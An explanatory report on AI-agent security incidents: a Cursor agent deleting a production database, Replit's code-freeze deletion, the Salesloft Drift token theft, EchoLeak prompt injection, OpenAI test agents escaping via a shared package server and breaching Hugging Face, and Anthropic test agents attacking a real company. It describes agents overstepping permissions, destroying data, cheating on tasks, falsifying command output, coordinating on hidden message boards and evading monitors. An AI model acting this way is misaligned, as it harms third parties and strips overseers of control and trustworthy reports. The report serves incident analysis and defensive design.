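Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented when Tom's Hardware published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

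Cooper of Railway told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token had called an old part of the system. Abdelwahab, also of Railway, conceded that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice of access obvious, and that the easiest path led to a token with too much access.

Railway could probably have prevented the loss more easily than anyone else involved. It already waited 48 hours before erasing a volume that a customer had deleted through its website, but it did not apply that delay to deletion requests from programs. After the incident, Railway extended the delay to those requests, delayed the deletion of backups as well, and promised to review how customers choose a token's access.

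The delay protects customers who delete a whole volume, but it doesn't cover every kind of data loss. When another customer, persone950, asked in *Database Recovery* for help recovering a production database deleted by mistake, Railway's automated support replied that it does not recover data "lost to user-initiated actions".

### Why the written rules did not limit the agent

Crane concluded that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing." A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a tool such as Cursor gives to the model. It changes what the model is likely to do, but Railway's system doesn't receive it and only checks whether the token permits the request. However clear PocketOS's rules were, they could not change what the token allowed the agent to do.

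Instructions help, but they are too unreliable to serve as access controls. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and it cheated on 50% of them. When instructed to report the problem instead of working around it, it cheated on 23%. In separate tests where the model operated a computer through its screen, it often took unapproved shortcuts even when the system prompt discouraged them.

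Coding tools add their own checks on top of the instructions, and these vary in strength. Cursor markets its Plan Mode as keeping the agent from changing anything until the user approves. According to Crane, a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode's enforcement in December 2025, after an agent kept running commands even though the user had told it not to run anything.

Requiring a person to approve each command is a weaker limit than it looks, because people rarely refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of such requests. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell as testers tired of the prompts, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more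 requests.

Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. An earlier version missed 17% of a harder set of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped what its user wanted. It usually identified the danger in the cases it missed, but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The gap between people and software may be smaller in practice, because Anthropic sells the product and ran these tests itself, and the testers were not working on their own projects. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

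Cursor now describes its own approval settings as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary". Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to the documentation, dates that clarification to June 2026, two months after the deletion. The approval settings apply more to running commands than to reading files. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the agent may by default read files outside its project without asking, and a token is useful to an agent once the agent has read it.

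Unlike an instruction, an enforced limit holds whatever the model does. Zed's developers, who make another code editor, tell users that instructions to leave certain files alone often work but aren't guaranteed to, and they use the operating system to confine the agent's commands in a sandbox. A token that could only manage domains would also have been an enforced limit, as would Railway's 48-hour delay, which lets the deletion request through but leaves time to cancel it.

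Abdelwahab also recommends connecting agents through a newer Railway service that offers a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens, and writes that this makes it impossible "for an agent to go rogue". That claim is too strong, because the fixed tools constrain an agent only if it has no other access, and PocketOS's agent could also use a powerful token on the same machine.

### The Replit deletion of July 2025

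A superficially similar case had occurred nine months earlier. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out an agent from the company Replit that builds software from plain-language instructions. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live company database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent also produced a confession, saying that it had panicked at empty query results and ignored an instruction not to proceed without human approval. Its claim that it panicked deserves the same scepticism as the PocketOS agent's claim that it guessed.

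The agents got their access in different ways, though. The PocketOS agent found a token in a file, while Replit's agent already had access to the database because working with it was part of building the application. When Lemkin declared a freeze, he told Replit's agent to stop making changes, but it still had permission to make them.

Applying least privilege to credentials would have protected PocketOS, because the agent could have finished its work without the domain token. It would have helped Lemkin less, because that agent needed a database to do its job. Its formal authority was too wide because it included live data, and the better protection would have been to assign the agent a test copy instead of the real database.

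## Tokens held by a connected chat assistant: Salesloft Drift, August 2025

In August 2025, intruders stole records from many companies that used Drift, an AI chat assistant for business websites. They broke into the systems of Drift's owner, Salesloft, and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software. The fault was not in Drift's behavior, as it was with the agents at PocketOS and Replit. The intruders used the tokens themselves, so a better-behaved model would not have prevented the theft.

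### How delegated access works

Drift got its tokens through OAuth, a standard way for a customer to let one application act on an account in another. The *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, says OAuth lets users do this "without sharing login credentials".

Suppose a company wants its chat assistant to look up customers in its sales database. An administrator clicks "connect" in the assistant's settings, logs in to the database and approves the connection. The database then issues tokens to the assistant's maker, usually an access token and a refresh token. The assistant sends the access token with each request. The access token soon expires, and the assistant uses the refresh token to get a new one. This can keep the connection open for months without anyone logging in again.

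This is safer than giving the application a password, because the application never receives the password and the customer can cancel one connection without disturbing the others. But somebody who steals the token doesn't have to log in, so a code sent to the administrator's phone won't stop them. The customer also has to trust the application's maker to store the token safely.

### From a code repository to customers' records

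Drift chatted with website visitors and helped sales staff follow up. According to The Record, Drift was a chatbot company that Salesloft had bought the year before, and customers typically connected its product to other systems to track their dealings with clients. The most important of these was Salesforce, an online service where companies keep records of customers, sales and support requests. Drift could also connect to the messaging service Slack, the marketing tool Pardot and Google email accounts. Each customer approved its own connections, but Salesloft held the resulting tokens for all customers.

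Salesloft hired Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, to investigate, and published the findings in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. The intruders had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They also used Salesloft's GitHub tokens to search for secrets, and took some of the secrets they found. Later they entered Drift's cloud environment and obtained the customers' tokens.

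Mandiant dates the start of the intrusion to March 22, four and a half months before the first known theft from a customer. CyberScoop pointed out in September that Salesloft had not explained how the intruders got into the GitHub account, and Mandiant's final summary doesn't explain it either. It also doesn't explain how they got from GitHub into Drift's cloud, though the stolen secrets are an obvious possibility.

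The thefts from customers' Salesforce accounts began as early as August 8 and continued until at least August 18, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the report from Google's Threat Intelligence Group. The intruders exported large volumes of records and then searched them for more credentials, including passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for the data service Snowflake. Larsen and colleagues judged that collecting credentials was the main aim.

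On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all the tokens that linked Drift to Salesforce. This cut off access to Salesforce through Drift, but the last known theft had already happened.

Salesloft initially said, wrongly, that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On August 28 Google's investigators confirmed that the intruders had also stolen tokens for Drift's email feature and had used them on August 9 to read mail in a very small number of accounts. Google then revoked those tokens, eight days after the Salesforce tokens were revoked. Some customers had connected Drift to other services with keys they managed themselves, and Salesloft could not cancel those keys. Salesloft took Drift offline on September 5 and brought the basic chat service back on September 16.

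The usual figure for the number of victims comes from Google, which told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. Some of these may have lost nothing. By early September only 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them, according to a later article in The Hacker News (2025), but that count leaves out any victims that had not disclosed it. Cloudflare, one of the victims, wrote that the breach affected hundreds of organisations, which seems a reasonable estimate.

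### What one connection exposed at Cloudflare

Cloudflare, which provides security and delivery services for websites, published an unusually detailed account of the breach (Cloudflare, 2025). It used Drift to let website visitors contact it and Salesforce to manage customer support. The intruders used the connection between the two to copy the text of Cloudflare's support cases, including customers' contact details and correspondence, but not attachments.

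Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to put credentials in support requests, but people sometimes paste them in while troubleshooting. The company searched the stolen text and found 104 tokens it had issued for its own services. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them. It could not replace credentials for other companies' systems, so it told customers to treat anything they had shared in a support case as compromised.

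The intruders first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on August 12. They spent some of the next few days studying how its support system worked, and on August 17 they exported the case text in just over three minutes. Cloudflare did not know that anything was wrong until Salesforce and Salesloft notified it on August 23, six days after the export. The intruders had deleted the export job to hide what they had done, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from the remaining logs.

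The loss was limited because Cloudflare's support records were in a separate system from the services it runs for customers, and its investigation found no intrusion into those services. Cloudflare also limited the loss by replacing the exposed tokens before anyone appears to have used them. This was partly luck, because the intruders had already held the text for at least nine days when it began replacing them.

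Cloudflare doesn't say exactly what Drift's account was permitted to do. According to its timeline, the intruders also counted its accounts, contacts and users and requested details of some users, so the permissions probably extended beyond support cases. A tool for chatting with website visitors has no obvious need to export all of a company's support correspondence, so this looks like incidental access. Cloudflare now advises companies to give outside applications only the access they need.

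Other customers' losses also depended on what they had connected. The security company Sophos used Drift but had never linked it to Salesforce, which greatly reduced the risk to its customers' data (Sophos, 2025). The software company Elastic found that its Salesforce records were untouched but that one email account had been exposed through Drift's email feature. At companies that had connected Google email, the intruders could reach only the accounts linked to Drift.

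Restricting where a token works could have helped too. Drift's legitimate requests all came from a known set of internet addresses, while the intruders connected from others. Salesloft told its partners to treat a successful connection from any other address as suspect. If customers' Salesforce accounts had accepted Drift's token only from the known addresses, the intruders could not have used it from their own machines. They might still have been able to send requests from inside Drift's cloud, which they had already entered.

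### Why one token store joins separate networks

Two companies that both use Drift may have no connection to each other, but a graph of reach that includes credentials has an arrow from Drift's token store to each of them. An intruder who controls the store is one step from every connected account. Segmenting a customer's own network doesn't remove that arrow, because the customer's records are at Salesforce and the request arrives there over the internet with a valid token.

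Drift's store of tokens gave access to hundreds of companies, whereas the refrigeration contractor's stolen login gave access only to Target. No Drift customer could see all the other connections that made the store so valuable to an attacker.

Access runs only from the token store to the customers' accounts, so breaking into one customer's Salesforce account does not in itself open another's. But credentials in the stolen records can give intruders access to other systems. For example, a token that a customer pasted into a Cloudflare support case can open that customer's own services. On August 9, three days before they entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account, the intruders tested a token that Cloudflare had issued to a customer. They may have been trying something like this, but the token was invalid. Cloudflare could not tell where the token came from, but thought another Drift customer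 was one possible source.

Salesloft had separated Drift from its main sales product, where Mandiant found only limited reconnaissance. The separation may have protected that product, but it could not protect customers whose tokens were on the Drift side.

### Steering an assistant instead of stealing its token

An outsider can also misuse an assistant's access without taking the token. EchoLeak, a flaw that Microsoft patched in 2025, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a worker's email and files. Capstone Technologies Group's *GTG-1002 Abuses Claude Code While EchoLeak Hits Microsoft 365 Copilot* classes it as "zero-click", meaning the victim did not have to click on anything. An outsider could place text among the material the assistant read, and that text could lead it to disclose information its user was allowed to see. This is a version of the confused deputy problem,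 in which a program uses its legitimate access for the wrong party. Restricting a token to known addresses does not prevent it, because the request comes from the right program at the right address. Limiting what the assistant can read while it handles text from outsiders, and where it can send information, helps more.

### The same pattern in 2026

At least two incidents in 2026 closely resembled the Drift breach. The first began at Context AI, whose office suite used AI agents to build documents, spreadsheets and presentations. An optional feature let the agents act in a user's other applications. According to Context AI's *Security Update* (2026), at least one employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

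In March 2026 an attacker entered Context AI's cloud environment and probably took tokens belonging to some of its users. Vercel (2026) reported that the attacker then took over a Vercel employee's Google account and used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there into Vercel's internal systems. The attacker decrypted stored settings belonging to some of Vercel's customers. The customers had not marked these settings as "sensitive", but they could still contain passwords and keys, and Vercel urged customers to replace any that did.

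In March, Context AI shut down the affected cloud environment and believed it had stopped the intrusion. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken tokens as well. Shutting down the environment would not have canceled any tokens already copied from it. Vercel traces the incident to the break-in at Context AI, while Context AI points out that Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant broad access. Both are probably right, and a limit at either company could have prevented the incident.

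In June 2026 intruders broke into Klue, which sells information about business competitors, and stole the tokens that connected its product to customers' Salesforce accounts and other services. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026), citing an account by the security company Huntress, reports that the intruders used an old credential that Klue had created for a prototype and never disabled after abandoning the prototype. According to ThaiCERT's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Affects Some Customer Data* (2026), they planted code in Klue's system to collect the tokens.

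Klue reacted much faster than Salesloft had. Datadog Security Labs saw the first suspicious activity on June 11, and Klue noticed unusual connections and cut off access to Salesforce the next day. Even so, FINRA counted more than a dozen organisations that had confirmed they were affected, several of them security companies. A day is long enough for this kind of theft, since the main export at Cloudflare took about three minutes.

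It is less clear whether the same people were responsible. SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) attributes the Drift and Klue thefts, and another at the software company Gainsight, to a group called ShinyHunters. FINRA names a different group, Icarus, for Klue, and Google's report on Drift identifies the intruders only by Google's own label, UNC6395. The method is better established. Salesforce (2026) said that the Klue theft did not arise from a vulnerability in its platform, and Google's investigators had reached the same conclusion about Drift.

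Huntress was itself one of Klue's affected customers. The intruders copied business contacts, price quotes and sales notes from its Salesforce account, but Huntress found no compromised credentials belonging to its customers, partners or employees. The intruders therefore seem to have taken only sales records from Huntress, whereas Cloudflare had to find and replace 104 tokens.

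## A server shared by many agents: OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and, without anyone directing them, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could all use one server that supplied software packages. They used it to exchange messages and eventually to reach the internet.

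Most of the public information about events inside OpenAI comes from the technical report that OpenAI published in August. Hugging Face, the victim, gave its first account in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

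### The tests and the package server

The agents' task was ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which a model has to attack a piece of software through one specified flaw. An agent proves success by retrieving a "flag", data that the software protects. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it had turned off the filters that normally block hacking.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, according to Wijk and colleagues. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release it. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public with more safeguards.

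Each agent worked in its own container, an isolated environment created for a single run. The agents sometimes needed packages of ready-made code, which programmers routinely download from public websites. OpenAI didn't want the containers to contact those websites directly, so it ran a package server, JFrog's Artifactory, inside its research network. Many containers logged in to the server with the same credential.

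This was a sensible way to reduce outbound access, but it put every agent one step from a server that could fetch material from the internet. It also put the agents within two steps of one another, like the machines in the ten-segment network with a shared service.

### Messages between separate agents

The agents began leaving each other messages in May, without exploiting any flaw. On May 8, during training, one agent had a spreadsheet task that required online files it couldn't reach. It tried to make the package server fetch them and failed, but the attempt accidentally left a file on the server.

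On May 12, another agent was missing a protein database file. It worked out that an agent in a different environment might have the file and might see a note on the server, so it left one: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents found notes like this while exploring the server and began adding their own, and over time the notes became a message board.

The agents passed information to one another using only the shared credential, even though none had permission to act in another's container. OpenAI had issued the credential for installing packages, but it also let an agent write something that other agents could read.

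By May 26, agents had also found a flaw in the package server that let them reach the internet, and they found others after OpenAI rebuilt the server in July.

### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to notice what was happening before the agents reached Hugging Face.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI's report describes no response |
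| June 27 | An alert about scanning inside the research network, which responders traced to ExploitGym | Advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 5 | The package server had failed under heavy use, and someone had taken administrator control of it | Took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on July 7 |

The June alert was the best opportunity. Agents had gained administrator control of the package server only the day before, and the responders correctly worked out that agents were using it as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. They had most of the facts but treated the activity as a side effect of a hacking test. According to OpenAI, in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not appreciate the message board or its significance.

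On July 5 and 6, OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, stopped giving new runs the shared credential, blocked the vulnerable parts of the server and restricted the requests that agents could make. The rebuilt server also started without the old messages. But agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on July 8, within about a day of the tests resuming. That afternoon they were leaving messages again, this time in the names of folders they created on the server.

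Removing the shared credential did not stop the messages. Wijk and colleagues explain that the agents could still create folders with the minimal permissions needed to install packages, and Artifactory isn't designed to stop its users from communicating. A narrower credential might not have helped either. To stop the messages, OpenAI would have had to keep each agent's activity on the server separate or give each group of agents its own server.

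Another reason clearing the old messages had limited value is that OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier message board and internet route were available. OpenAI later found that this training had reinforced the use of improvised ways to communicate.

### From exposed credentials to private code

On July 9 an agent tried to connect directly to the internet, and OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection. The agent then reached the internet through the package server, a route those controls didn't cover.

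Several agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about their tasks. On July 10 one of them found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, checked that the accounts could write to the platform, and posted the credentials on the message board. Wijk and colleagues describe the same discovery but mention only two working credentials. The difference probably doesn't matter much, since one account that could upload data would have been enough for the next step.

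These credentials belonged to ordinary users and gave no direct permission over Hugging Face's internal systems. But Hugging Face's servers automatically process datasets that users upload, and early on July 11 a barrier in that process failed. One of the company's production machines, which ran its live service, exposed credentials for the production environment. Those credentials were on the agents' message board 26 minutes later.

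That afternoon an agent ran its own commands on a worker, one of the machines that process datasets. Agents eventually did the same on 41 workers. They collected more credentials as they went, and in under 13 hours they had gone from running commands on one worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together). This lateral movement was very fast compared with Target, where the intruders took more than two weeks to get their malware onto most of the registers.

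OpenAI's summary lists administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster. Its detailed account describes this as "read-only inventory access", meaning the agents could see what was there but not change it. In two other clusters, however, the agents started their own programs, so they could change parts of Hugging Face's systems as well as look at them.

Hugging Face had put its private code repositories behind an additional network barrier, but the workers could reach a credential for its virtual private network (VPN), which lets computers elsewhere join a company's internal network. The agents found the credential on the evening of July 11, used it about a day later to connect an outside machine, and downloaded four private repositories early on July 13.

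An agent also altered a private repository and proposed a change to the company's code, but the change never reached its live software. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site, and verified that the software it distributes was clean.

### Where a narrow permission held

An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol took over a worker and obtained its temporary credential, which let it read little more than information about that machine and the program running there. The system denied the agent's requests for a list of other resources in the cluster and for the secrets stored there.

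The agent had already got past the barrier around the worker, but the credential gave it little access, which is how least privilege is meant to work.

An agent got much further with a different credential on another worker. It used that credential to read a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. From the secret, it learned of about 54 possible destinations, including the cluster where it gained administrator-level access. One narrow credential limited the agent that held it, but could not protect Hugging Face while other agents held broader ones and shared what they found.

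### Accounts on other services

The agents also used accounts and machines belonging to people who had no part in the tests. On July 9 they found a credential exposed in a public archive of pasted text. It was for an account at a company that OpenAI calls only Organization 1. For four days the agents used the account to store files, including more stolen credentials. OpenAI found no sign that they had affected the company beyond that account.

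Agents also took over a test application hosted on Modal, a cloud computing service. It gave them a more flexible internet connection than the package server did, and they used it as a base for the attack. They needed no credential to enter it. Willison (2026) quotes Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, telling Reuters that a customer had published an "unauthenticated endpoint", which let anyone on the internet run code there. Bubna said that Modal's platform was not compromised.

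Hugging Face was at first wrong about who was responsible for this application and corrected its account on July 30, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. An unknown third party had set up the application and labelled it CyberGym, the name of a similar hacking test. ExploitGym's maintainers were not involved.

The application also contained login details for an email account. One agent considered using them to ask a researcher for access to a private dataset, and asked the others for "CONSENT_or_VETO". Another agent objected that this would be social engineering, or manipulating a person to get access, and the first agent dropped the idea. The login details were already available, so this objection is the only thing known to have prevented the email. The agent that objected had itself found the Hugging Face credentials and was the first to get production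 credentials out of the company's servers.

### How the companies found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, using a monitoring system in which language models sort through security alerts. The company cut the agents off on July 13 and publicly disclosed the intrusion on July 16. At that point it knew that a group of AI agents had attacked it, but not which model they used or who had been running them.

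Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions taken between July 9 and July 13 and estimated that the intrusion into its systems lasted roughly two and a half days, according to the excerpt in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The worst of the lateral movement happened over a weekend. Hugging Face then changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a person within minutes on any day of the week.

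Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

Two days later, an alert about OpenAI's own systems led to the discovery. Agents running on another internal model had found key material that earlier agents had left in a part of the package server that anyone could read without logging in. They used it to regain administrator control of the server. As with the token in PocketOS's file, the agents used a leftover credential that they had not put there themselves.

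OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19, but responders did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 entries in the service where OpenAI kept secrets for its systems. They also gained full control of one of the machines under the package server.

The link to Hugging Face emerged on July 20, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored at Organization 1 and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. It had also seen the address of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

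It is less clear what ended the attack. Many of the agents' runs stopped at the same moment early on July 12, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The researchers don't know why, but think something outside the agents' control ended the runs. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face cut off access. But about 23 hours after the other agents stopped, the remaining ones used access they had already collected to download the private code.

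### Why the agents kept going

Many of the ExploitGym tasks may have been impossible. Models had made many attempts at the 898 tasks but had never solved 198 of them (22%), and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work.

The research model's training had encouraged persistence and sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the website gave it no way to set one. The agent discovered that its browser had full administrative rights over the machine, used them to change the time, and received a reward, which reinforced the use of incidental access. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased during one of the training runs used to produce the model.

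The agents could have cheated without attacking Hugging Face. Within four hours of starting the main message board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026) with the same title as the full assessment. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they got each flag. They spent days trying to fool this check, but OpenAI's version of the test didn't have one, so they could have just submitted the flags.

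OpenAI's report says that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think that learning how the scorer worked was the more important motive. They used a language model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers did not check the classifications in detail, and many agents had both motives, so the two accounts differ in emphasis more than they contradict each other.

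### What the outside assessment adds

Wijk and colleagues agree with OpenAI that the package server played a central role, and give a much better idea of the scale. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, roughly 1,200 found the main message board and used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. But of 533 agents already on the board when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in.

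The agents' reasoning often showed that they understood the limits of their formal authority. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did, though they sometimes led agents to hold back from a particular step, and one agent refused to take part at all. The researchers found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human what other agents were doing, and no agent tried to.

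The two reports also differ on the records. Wijk and colleagues found small tests of falsified command output in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI wrote that no attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

The assessment warrants caution. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove non-public information, and the researchers could not run the main model themselves. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

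Some commenters on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, objected to calling the work independent. One argued that OpenAI's power to redact the report and refuse future access gave it broad editorial control. Another pointed out that OpenAI twice invited the researchers back when the original data proved inadequate. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from allowing such investigations affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

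The restrictions matter most for OpenAI's safeguards and missed warnings, because the researchers had agreed not to assess them and OpenAI is still the main public source on both. The evidence about the access used against Hugging Face is stronger, because Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its own side before it knew who was responsible, and the credentials and accounts it found matched those in OpenAI's files.

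### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI concluded that denying agents direct internet access is not enough if they can reach shared services that provide "transitive paths outside the intended environment". These are indirect routes, like the agents' route to the internet through the package server. Hugging Face's VPN and the test application on Modal also gave agents routes to systems they could not reach directly.

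On July 20 OpenAI blocked the research containers' access to the package server, which it later removed from that environment. It also initially cut off all outbound access. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it.

OpenAI's longer-term plan bars high-risk runs from any direct or indirect internet access, except for a service that provides stored copies of web content. Two independent layers of controls enforce the limits, one around each sandbox and one around the wider cluster, and agents should not be able to change either layer. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that agents can still use.

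The exception for stored web content needs particular care. In May, agents in separate research used a similar service, WebCache, to find six exposed Hugging Face tokens. They then created a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay to other websites. This episode shows that a service meant for reading the web can also let agents write to it. OpenAI found no connection between the episode and the July attack.

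The plan also includes better monitoring. OpenAI says that its new system, which examines agents' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but in June a person investigated an alert and let the test continue. The new rule for responding to alerts may matter more. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

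OpenAI also tested the models with the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its products. In preliminary experiments on ExploitGym, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100. Instructions had a far smaller effect on Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's tests, though the two companies measured different things.

The result is encouraging for ordinary users of OpenAI's products, but the safeguard has limits. The report names ChatGPT's software in one place and Codex's in another, and it doesn't separate the effects of the software and the instructions. The ExploitGym agents already had instructions to use only the specified flaw, and many of them worked hard to get around them.

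A low rate of bad behaviour also protects less when agents share what they find. In this attack, a single agent found the 14 user credentials and made them available to all the rest. If only 1% of the 700 agents that joined the attack had done so, there would still have been seven, though this is a rough illustration because the agents influenced one another.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI seems to agree, since it is changing its training as well as its network. Its disclosure also prompted Anthropic to review its own security tests. Still, some of the access was avoidable regardless of how the models behaved. Agents that only need packages could get them from a read-only copy on a server with no route to the internet. They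 could still try to attack that server, but controlling it would give them much less access.

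## Security tests that could reach the real internet: Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each discovered that agents in their hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations. Unlike OpenAI's agents, which had to get out of a restricted network before they could reach Hugging Face, these agents had an open route to the internet. The route was a mistake in Anthropic's tests and deliberate in AISI's.

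Anthropic began reviewing its test runs on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. It reviewed 141,006 runs and reported three incidents a week later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth incident in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The four incidents cover seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work by a single agent.

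### What the models knew about the tests

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag tests. The tester gives a model a fictional scenario and hides a piece of secret information, the flag, on another machine. The model has to break in and retrieve it by whatever method it can find. Anthropic runs these tests before releasing a model and, like OpenAI, switches off its filters against hacking during them. The models in these incidents still had their usual safety training.

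An outside firm, Irregular, built the tests. Anthropic told each model in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines could reach the internet. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

Either fault might have been harmless without the other. If a model really has no internet access, anything it can reach is part of the exercise, and it doesn't need a list of permitted targets. Once the connection was open, the model could reach other people's computers, and the only safeguard was its own judgement about what was part of the exercise.

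### A real company with the fictional company's name

In four of the seven runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a particular user of a fictional company's chat application. Each agent worked alone, on a machine with the same direct internet connection, which the task didn't require.

In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model attacked the simulated application for about 1,800 actions without finding the flag. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the company and found a real company with a nearly identical name and a live application on the internet.

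Across the four runs, the model took credentials and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In the run studied most closely, it also downloaded users' email addresses, read their chat histories and deleted a user's account. That attack ended when the company's system stopped responding. The model recognised in every run that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason.

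According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Opus 4.7 assumed that the company was in scope because it could reach the company's site from the exercise network and the name matched. Neither fact was evidence that the company had authorized the attack, since a working connection shows only that nothing blocks access, and a matching name may be a coincidence. Opus 4.7 in effect reversed Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults by treating a system as permitted unless it was told otherwise.

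The researchers tested this by pausing the transcript at various points and asking the model questions. The model answered that the company was real in 89% of its answers, and that the model was authorised to access the system in 75%. When asked to weigh the possibilities, it assigned average probabilities of 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to a system built for the exercise, and 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise.

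When the researchers asked the model who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not cover such a system. But the model rarely raised the issue itself. When the researchers reran key moments of the attack, its reasoning questioned ownership or authorisation in 1.5% of the reruns.

They also edited what the model saw before letting it continue, a method called resampling:

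| What the researchers added | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted against the real site | Reruns in which it did more than read |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% | 17% |
| A notice from the site that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| An operator's note prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Information about authorisation made a large difference, while more proof that the company was real made almost none because the model already believed it. This is encouraging for people who write instructions for agents, but it does little to help the affected company, which had no reason to expect an agent from somebody else's test.

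Irregular attributed the matching name to an oversight. Its engineers chose a fictional name that matched an existing web domain, and nobody noticed because the domain wasn't widely known, according to *AI Security Test Targeted Real Companies After a Naming Error* (Freestone, 2026). Freestone argues that an enforced access control should have separated simulated targets from real ones, but only a naming convention did.

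Freestone is an executive at Kiteworks, which sells data access controls, but concedes that such controls would not have restrained an agent attacking an outside company's site. Blocking the test machine's outbound access would have restrained it.

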